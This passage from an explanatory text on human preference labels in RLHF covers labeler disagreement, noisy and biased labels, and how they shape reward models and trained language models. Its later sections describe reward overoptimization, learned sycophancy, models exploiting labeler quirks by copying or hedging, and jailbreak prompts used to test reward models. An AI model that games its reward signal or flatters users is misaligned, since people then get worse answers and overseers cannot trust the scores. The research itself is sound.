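These priorities conflict when a customer asks for something potentially harmful. The same labeler, following both sets of instructions perfectly, could choose an output that fully complies under the training instructions and one that declines under the evaluation instructions.

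Ouyang and colleagues had a practical reason for the difference. Training a model to put harmlessness first requires deciding when it should refuse, and the right answer varies with an application's level of risk. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work, so the training labels for some comparisons reflected a temporary choice about priorities.

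Even the final instructions left room for disagreement. They told labelers to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output, but to choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Two people could accept this rule and still disagree about whether an output was "slightly" or "substantially" less truthful or harmless. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking which output one would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites labelers to use their own preferences.

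All 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey agreed or strongly agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do. They were only about half of the team, but their answers suggest that confusion about the task was not the main reason labelers disagreed on 27% of comparisons.

In at least one case, researchers stopped asking labelers whether each output was "potentially harmful" because answering required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

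### Sorting disagreements by cause

The early projects published too few disputed comparisons to show which causes were common. Zhang and colleagues studied the causes in two later datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. After leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, they found that people disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the remaining pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

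The researchers read 100 of these disputed pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reasonable reading of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
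| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to handle a possibly unsafe request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that a task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
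| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Whether a mistake is present and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In one underspecified task, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response introduced itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

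Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement came from individual preferences rather than labeler error. The frequencies only partly support this, because the list describes differences between responses and has no category for labeler carelessness. The "errors" in the last row are mistakes in the responses, which some labelers may have overlooked and others may have noticed but forgiven. The researchers also categorized only disputed pairs. Responses often differ in length even when labelers agree, so showing that length differences cause disagreement would require comparing how common they are in disputed and undisputed pairs. The three researchers' judgments about the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6, which indicates better agreement than is typical for preference labels but is far from perfect.

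People *strongly* preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These pairs are unlikely to be mostly toss-ups, because labelers who saw little difference between two responses should have reported ties or slight preferences. Carelessness could still produce a few strong preferences for the wrong response.

Expertise doesn't necessarily remove this kind of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts to their different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging can't resolve it. Averaging two approaches to therapy may produce a response that neither expert would give.

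Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotators, rather than treating what labelers disagree about as the explanation. They separately ask whether each source of variation is systematic or random. A preference for short answers could be either, since one labeler might always prefer them and another only when tired.

### How people read the responses

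Researchers can also look for carelessness by tracking how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed people blurred text that became readable only where they moved the mouse. Earlier research had found that this method gives results similar to eye tracking, and participants can do it at home. The study had 300 participants, and three of them judged each of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They matched the original crowdworkers' choices 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic's own researchers had reached on a sample of the company's data.

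People who disagreed read about the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%) and spent slightly longer per word (338 milliseconds compared with 315). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues interpreted as indecision. These findings fit hard comparisons better than people not bothering to read as the main cause of disagreement. However, the differences were small, and people may also read slowly because they are distracted.

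People returned to some part of the text in 54% of trials, and re-reading was more common among those who agreed, so it wasn't always a sign of indecision. Those who re-read usually finished with the response they then chose, perhaps to check their decision. People also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially the end of the response they rejected. This could cause errors, for example if the last sentence of a response corrected an earlier mistake.

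The study provides only weak evidence about competing criteria. After each choice, participants picked a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". If people disagreed because they applied different criteria, those who gave the same reason should have agreed more often, but the association between reasons and agreement just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). One of the available reasons, "more helpful", can also mean different things to different people.

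### What repeat judgments can separate

Having labelers judge the same comparisons again would show whether they make the same choices, which none of this evidence does. Because labelers rarely repeat a slip, the repeat judgments would also allow an estimate of how much disagreement is stable.

Suppose two people agree with each other on 72% of comparisons, and each person repeats their own choice 90% of the time when asked again. Suppose also that everyone has a settled choice on each comparison and occasionally gives the other answer by mistake, independently each time. A person's two answers match if both are mistakes or neither is, so a mistake rate of about 5% gives 90% self-agreement.

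Let $T$ be the share of comparisons on which two people's settled choices match. When their settled choices match, their answers match 90% of the time. When their settled choices differ, their answers match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. Therefore

$$0.72 = 0.9\,T + 0.1\,(1-T)$$

and $T$ is 0.775. Removing the slips would raise agreement from 72% to only 77.5%. Of the original 28 percentage points of disagreement, 22.5 would remain, so about four-fifths of the disagreement would be stable.

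The answer depends heavily on the rate of self-agreement:

| Agreement with own earlier choice | Agreement between people without slips | Share of disagreement that is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 86.7% | 48% |
| 85% | 81.4% | 66% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 95% | 74.4% | 91% |

If labelers were equally accurate and disagreed only through independent errors, they would match their own earlier choices no more often than they matched other people's. The same would be true if they effectively flipped a coin on every disputed comparison. Under either model, self-agreement in this example would be 72%, so a clearly higher rate would be evidence against both.

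Repeats have limits, though. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. People also change their minds when two outputs are equally good, and the calculation counts these changes as slips even if nobody was careless. Repeats also can't reveal habitual mistakes. A labeler who always skips the end of a long response would miss the same detail twice, and the calculation would count this as a stable difference. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn that someone who misunderstands a criterion may apply the wrong meaning very consistently.

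Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues published how often labelers made the same choice when shown the same comparison twice. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues gave the same comparisons to different labelers, and their check for drift repeated a type of comparison rather than individual comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

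This information would have been cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person, which would give a fairly precise estimate of self-agreement for a team of 40 but only a rough one for any individual. For a person with 20 repeats and 90% self-agreement, the standard error is about 7 points.

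### Repeated and similar judgments in newer data

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, with a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. If the 68% figure is accurate, inconsistency alone would explain all the disagreement in the example above, without any stable differences between labelers. The participants were judging personalized answers to their own questions, however, so nobody knows how often other people would have agreed with them.

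Ties may also have lowered the self-agreement figure. All 75 comparisons began with a definite preference, and the study counted a repeat as consistent only if the person preferred the same response again, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" would have counted as inconsistent. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If ties were equally common in the repeats, people would have preferred the same response in about 83% of the cases where they expressed a preference both times. With 72% agreement between people, that rate would make about 60% of the disagreement stable.

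Ghafouri and colleagues had much more data but few exact repeats, so they compared ratings that the same person had given to similar items. The ratings came from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

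These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because similar items can deserve different ratings. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person had rated different responses to the same prompt. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of pairs that probably includes many more such cases.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent ratings differed in the direction they expected. A stricter count in the same paper gives 11.6%. It includes only ratings that differed in the wrong direction, or by more than 30 points on prompts the researchers considered equivalent.

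The three equivalent pairs provide the best evidence that wording affected people's answers. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the minimum to a reworded version. The average ratings for the two versions differed by 15 points, so people tended to react to the wording in the same direction, and averaging more labels would not remove that effect. The difference could be partly reasonable, though, since one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown.

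PRISM also contained 44 cases in which a person gave different ratings to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 to be "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real preference but had to give a rating anyway. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

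These cases show that exact contradictions occur, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The ratings came from ordinary conversations rather than a planned test, so earlier messages may have affected some of them. The classification also relies on the researchers' own view of which exchanges could produce a real preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is not just random error, because it is related to how harmful people think the prompts are. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of participants gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts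 from severe ones could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rated every prompt on a theme as extremely harmful would look reliable.

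## What disagreement does to a reward model

Developers train a reward model only on the labelers' choices, with no record of who made each choice or whether that person was careless, undecided or certain. The harm from disagreement therefore depends on whether the disagreement follows a pattern the model can learn, such as a preference for length. Reidsma and Carletta made the same argument about machine learning in general.

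### How training pools single labels

The early projects usually collected one label per comparison, so there were no other labels to correct a mistake. Training still averages over people, because a reward model scores every output with the same parameters. Suppose each of 1,000 comparisons pairs a summary that covers more of the post with one that is easier to read, and a different labeler judges each pair. If 700 of them choose coverage, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which predicts a 70% chance of that choice. A thousand labels on a single pair, split the same way, would give the same difference, provided nothing else about the texts helps predict the choices.

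Pooling labels cancels errors only if the model doesn't memorize individual labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on each comparison only once, which limits memorization. Pooling also combines labels from people with different standards, even if those people never judged the same pair.

### Random flips and score gaps

Suppose 90% of labelers would choose A over B if they judged carefully, and slips then reverse 17% of all labels, whichever output they favor. The share of labels for A becomes 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17, or about 76%. In general, if $p$ is the careful share and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the observed share $p'$ satisfies

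$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The flips shrink A's lead but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

| Careful share for A | True score gap | Share after 17% flips | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56.6% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 66.5% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 76.4% | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 82.3% | 1.54 |

If 17% of labels are flipped at random, the reward model learns smaller gaps between outputs. Large gaps shrink most, and no learned gap can exceed ln(0.83/0.17), or 1.59. The model would still rank the outputs correctly, but it would underestimate how much better a clearly superior output is. The flips also make each label less informative, so detecting the same preference in a nearly even pair with the same confidence takes about 2.3 times as many labels (1/0.66²).

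Some one-sided errors have the same effect as random flips. If labelers lean toward whichever output appears first, but A appears first only half of the time, the bias favors A and B equally often. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. When a model's preference for A over B is always the negative of its preference for B over A, as with a difference between two scores, unequal error rates for the two positions have the same effect on training as equal ones.

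### Errors that depend on the output

Errors that depend on an output's content don't cancel in this way. Suppose 70% of labelers would choose a short answer over a long one if they read both carefully, but 40% of those labelers skim and pick the long one because it looks thorough. Nobody errs in the other direction. The short answer then gets 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, of the labels. Its score relative to the long answer falls from +0.85 to −0.32, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

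These errors affect 28% of all labels. If the same number of labels had been flipped at random, the short answer would have kept 59% of the labels and a higher score.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Stable differences cause another problem, because a choice between two outputs shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 prefer A by one unit each and 40 prefer B by five units each. The preferences for A total 60 units and those for B total 200. If everyone chooses the output they prefer, A still gets 60% of the labels and the higher score. Comparing these totals assumes that a unit means the same for each person, which the choices can't establish.

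Random error can help here. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those with a one-unit preference for A pick it only 73% of the time, while those with a five-unit preference for B pick it more than 99% of the time. A's share of the votes falls to 44%, and B gets the higher score. People with weak preferences make more errors, so their votes partly cancel out. Training labelers to be more consistent would remove this effect.

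*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If developers train the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

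### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but is missing from a reward model's input, such as a labeler's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. For comparisons, an output's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another output.

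The result follows from how training fits the scores. With unlimited data, every pair equally common and a separate score for each output, the best-fitting scores $r$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. Each output's predicted average win rate has to match its actual one, and a higher win rate requires a higher score. The individual pairs don't have to match.

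Suppose summary A is thorough, B is brief and clear, and C is brief and clumsy. Sixty percent of labelers rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike long summaries so much that they rank the three B, C, A.

| Summary | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B has the highest average, so it gets the highest score. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A and predict that 42% of people will choose A over B, but 60% do. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of outputs to compare can therefore determine which standard the scores reflect, even if every labeler is perfectly consistent. The early projects did not sample pairs uniformly, and a neural network can't give every output a separate score, so the theorem describes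 their reward models only approximately.

The theory also separates random error from stable differences. If hidden context shifts people's valuations independently for each output and with the same distribution, as random error does, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value, under a mild condition on that distribution. If it affects some outputs differently from others, the two rankings can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that average value is always the better target, since a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average, which could be dangerous.

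Researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which crowdworkers judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a model was trained on both sets, nothing in its input showed which criterion the crowdworker had used. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

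They address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. On the combined data, one version of this model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time when responses were ranked by average score, but only 13.4% of the time when they were ranked by the low end of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A wide range identifies responses on which the two standards conflict, so a cautious developer can avoid them.

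### Agreement rates and the limit on accuracy

As the 2026 research reports showed, a reward model can match a labeler's choices more often than two labelers match each other, because only one labeler's mistakes affect the comparison. The limits below follow arithmetically from the agreement rate, and none of the early projects published them.

For each comparison, let $v$ be the share of people who choose the more popular output minus the share who choose the other. Two people agree with probability $(1+v^2)/2$. A model that always picks the more popular output matches a random labeler with probability $(1+v)/2$, and no model can do better without knowing who the labeler is. An agreement rate of 73% means that $v^2$ averages 0.46. Since $v$ lies between 0 and 1, its own average must satisfy

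$$0.46 \le \bar{v} \le \sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$$

The best possible accuracy is therefore between the agreement rate of 73% and about 84%. It is 73% if some comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin flips, and about 84% if labelers err at the same rate on every comparison.

The results from averaging labels in the 2020 project suggest a limit between these extremes. The results are consistent with a mixture in which 19% of comparisons were toss-ups and labelers were right 87% of the time on the rest, which would limit a reward model to predicting about 80% of labelers' choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of their training labelers' choices, almost the same as those labelers' agreement rate, but this doesn't show that the models had learned all they could.

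A model given each labeler's standard could exceed the 84% limit if the disagreement came from stable differences between labelers. But a model at the limit on single labels may already score the more popular output higher every time, in which case its apparent errors don't need fixing.

### Removing the weakest labels

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out lower-quality labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Labels that labelers had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but it was still better to include them. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

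We would expect this if the errors in the weak labels were mostly random. Labels that are right 60% of the time still favor the correct answer on average, although it takes many of them to match one reliable label. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their dataset raised accuracy by about 1.1%. If halving it lowered accuracy by about as much, a filter that removed half of the labels needed only a small benefit to make up for the loss, but the filters they tried usually didn't provide even that.

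By contrast, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of its data with the lowest "preference strength", a computed measure of how clearly one response is better, significantly harmed the reward model. Reversing the labels identified as incorrect by this measure improved accuracy on validation data. The two findings are compatible, because labels that are right slightly more than half of the time help the model even though labels that are usually wrong harm it. But a measure like this can't distinguish mistakes from the consistent preferences of a minority. Reversing the minority's labels would also improve accuracy on data that mostly reflects the majority, but it would remove the only evidence that the minority exists.

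### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of random error by flipping labels in four public datasets, including Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their highest accuracy.

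Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half of the choices right. For example, a model whose highest accuracy was 70% would fall to 63% if it kept 90% of that accuracy, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. The lowest figure, 78.9%, was for a 7B model on Anthropic's data. If that model's highest accuracy had also been 70%, it would fall to about 55%.

The predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, which is what the formula for random flips implies. The shift was fastest for Anthropic's data and one other dataset. They suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with, which would fit the low agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers.

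On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels even lowered the reward model's calibration error, from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The original model had been overconfident, and the flips reduced its confidence. The lower error doesn't make it a better reward model because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning would have no calibration error.

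*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Random labels do less damage than reversed ones because they are often right by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were random. The loss was larger on difficult chat comparisons and reasoning, where accuracy matters most, so a good overall score can hide the damage there.

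### Effects on the trained language model

A reward model's average accuracy can be misleading because training favors the outputs with the highest scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Suppose the quality of outputs follows a bell curve, and the scores contain independent errors with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs is then about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 if the scores were perfect. Its score is also too high by about 1.8 standard deviations, although the errors average zero across all outputs.

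Real scores are less reliable, especially for outputs unlike those in the training data. Past a certain point, training can keep raising the score while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement, trained smaller reward models on the resulting labels, and used the gold model to judge the final outputs.

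With the noisy labels, preventing overoptimization of a single reward model required a large penalty for moving away from the original language model, which noticeably reduced performance. Using five reward models and lowering the scores of outputs on which they disagreed allowed a penalty one-twentieth as large. For picking the best of many outputs, these methods improved performance by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The five models were trained on the same flipped labels, so they probably shared some of the resulting errors.

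Later work confirms that random labeling errors reduce quality, but that training is usually still worthwhile. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise lowered the gold score for every training method it tested. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that each additional 10 points of noise reduced the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points while noise was below 30%, but could reduce it by 20 to 30 points once noise was above 40%. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons.

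Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a theoretical reason for this resilience. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the language model may move from its starting point, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

with or without Bradley–Terry noise. Noise lowers the guaranteed improvement by a constant factor but doesn't change the form of the law. The proof scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, much like a Borda count, and random errors average out as the number of comparisons grows. In experiments that used a large reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fit the results well with and without noisy labels. The law also implies that developers should allow more optimization only as they collect more data, because a small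 dataset can't support a large move.

Errors that depend on the outputs can do much more damage. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to reverse using features such as response length. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows their results for a small, one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is how often the model ranked two responses correctly, and the win rate is how often another language model preferred its responses to those it gave before DPO.

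| Labels flipped | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only about five points but made the model's responses worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, the win rate first fell and then recovered, even as accuracy dropped almost to chance. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the trained model on both datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in response quality on HH_Golden partly to the large differences between its preferred and rejected responses, which make overfitting easier. They did not test random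 flips at the same rates, so we can't tell from the table how much of the damage came from the pattern of the errors.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, claim that optimization amplifies label errors in general. They trained language models with several reward models and found that methods for ignoring suspect labels improved safety scores, in one case from 0.727 to 0.745. Handling noise better can therefore help, but the experiment doesn't test for amplification, because they didn't train a language model on clean labels or vary the amount of optimization.

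Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, exactly when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among high-scoring responses. They trace this overrepresentation to systematic bias in the labelers' choices. Random error alone does not produce it on average. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement, and optimization then changed the language model's behavior in every configuration.

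The same mathematics applies when labelers make no errors but have different tastes. In the idealized solution that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a language model starts by writing detailed and brief summaries equally often, and 60% of labelers prefer the detailed ones, which gives those a score 0.41 higher. The model would then write detailed summaries 60% of the time with $\beta$ equal to 1, matching the labelers' split, and 98% of the time with $\beta$ equal to 10. Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their main runs, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 20. At that strength, the ideal solution is 99.97% detailed summaries, and the 40% of people who prefer brief ones would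 almost never get one, though actual training stops short of this solution.

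## Errors that labelers share, and whose judgment was the target

Optimizing a model on labelers' judgments reinforces the mistakes most of them make, just as it reinforces the tastes most of them share. A high agreement rate does not reveal these mistakes.

Suppose that on 20% of comparisons, one answer contains a persuasive falsehood that leads 90% of labelers to choose it. On the other 80%, labelers make independent errors and are right 80% of the time. Two labelers will agree on 82% of the misleading comparisons but only 68% of the ordinary ones. If a developer keeps only the comparisons on which three labelers all agree, the share of wrong labels falls from 34% to 27%. But the misleading comparisons grow from 20% to 26% of the data, and they account for about 96% of the remaining wrong labels.

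### Length as a possible shared error

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people's choices matched simple rules, such as always choosing the longer summary. Labelers might favor longer summaries because they look more thorough, whether or not they are better. If labelers share this tendency, combining several labels should cancel some of their independent errors and make the tendency more visible. The last column below shows how a majority of three would choose if every labeler had the same tendency on every pair.

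| Comparisons | Single labelers chose the longer summary | Ensembles chose the longer summary | Predicted for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 54.4% ± 1.3% | 60.6% ± 4.0% | 56.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% ± 0.6% | 55.0% ± 5.1% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B model trained with feedback | 55.8% ± 2.2% | 80.0% ± 8.9% | 58.7% |
| News summaries, 6.7B supervised model | 62.4% ± 1.4% | 57.5% ± 7.7% | 68.2% |

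The match with length rose in two sets and fell in the other two. The standard error of the 80% figure is what about 20 comparisons would produce, so the figure amounts to roughly 16 out of 20. Weighted by precision, the four changes average a rise of 4.0 ± 2.9 points, which is compatible with both no strengthening and the small amount that the last column predicts. The ensembles and the single labelers may also have judged different comparisons.

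Even a clear preference for longer summaries would not necessarily be an error, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues said that judging quality involved "an arbitrary decision" about how to trade length against coverage. On pairs from the 1.3B model, the researchers chose the longer summary 55.5% ± 4.3% of the time, about as often as the labelers did. Comparing labelers with researchers therefore could not have exposed a bias toward length, if there was one.

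Labelers' lean toward longer summaries affected the models trained on their feedback, which learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7B model's advantage over the supervised model. The researchers estimated this by predicting labelers' choices from the two models being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal. With that adjustment, labelers would still have preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

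Another experiment gives better evidence of an error, although the error was in the reward model. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and a separate group judged the results without knowing which version had been edited. The 6.7B reward model, which had learned from people's choices, scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model favored it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Length may be easier for a model to detect than most of the qualities labelers care about, in which case a slight preference for longer summaries in the labels could become stronger in the model's scores.

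### Errors that come from the instructions

Labelers can also share an error because they follow researchers' instructions. In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying. Copied sentences are rarely inaccurate, so labelers who followed the instructions would tend to reward them. Apart from following instructions, some labelers also seem to have used copying as a shortcut for checking accuracy.

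The summarization models trained by Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied from the source text, and labelers preferred their summaries even to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of labelers that trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those labelers' judgments, but not that the judgments capture what the researchers care about, and training rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in them.

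InstructGPT may have learned to hedge in a similar way. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers may then have favored answers that sounded cautious, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

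This was only a suspicion, since Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the behavior and did not report training a model on labels collected without the instruction. If they were right, the labelers who followed the instruction most faithfully would have contributed most to the problem, and screening for agreement with researchers would have favored those labelers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the opposite error, a bias toward answers that are fluent and confident but wrong, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Asking labelers to reward humility is a reasonable defense against that bias, but it can teach a model to be vague about questions with clear answers.

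### Whose judgment the labels represented

Calling any of these choices an error requires a standard. The 2020 project used the researchers' own judgment of how faithfully a summary conveys a post to someone who reads only the summary. Labelers' agreement with the researchers could not show whether that judgment was right. A more independent test would be to give people only the summaries and check what they understood about the posts.

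The labelers had all learned to choose as a few OpenAI researchers would, so their own backgrounds mattered less than they otherwise would have. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave, they thought researchers' labels would probably be the wrong "gold standard," and they recommended that people from the affected groups help define good behavior and work as labelers.

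InstructGPT was closer to that second case. Its labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about unusual cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project the company selected those customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Customers' interests can differ from their users' interests. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

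Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They did not claim that the labelers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences. They argued that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, or whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

The InstructGPT researchers doubted that the average labeler is always the right target. They suggested that if a text mainly affects a minority group, labelers from that group should perhaps count for more. This would be difficult with a team of 40. If four labelers belonged to the group, giving them half of the total weight would mean counting each of their labels nine times as heavily as anyone else's. The weighted average would be only about as precise as an unweighted average of 14 people, and half of it would depend on the habits of four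 people. Most InstructGPT comparisons also had only one label, so the researchers often could not see where the group's judgments differed.

Another option they raised was to train models that can represent the preferences of different groups. That avoids averaging those preferences, but someone still has to decide which groups to represent, and a model built for one group can affect people outside it.

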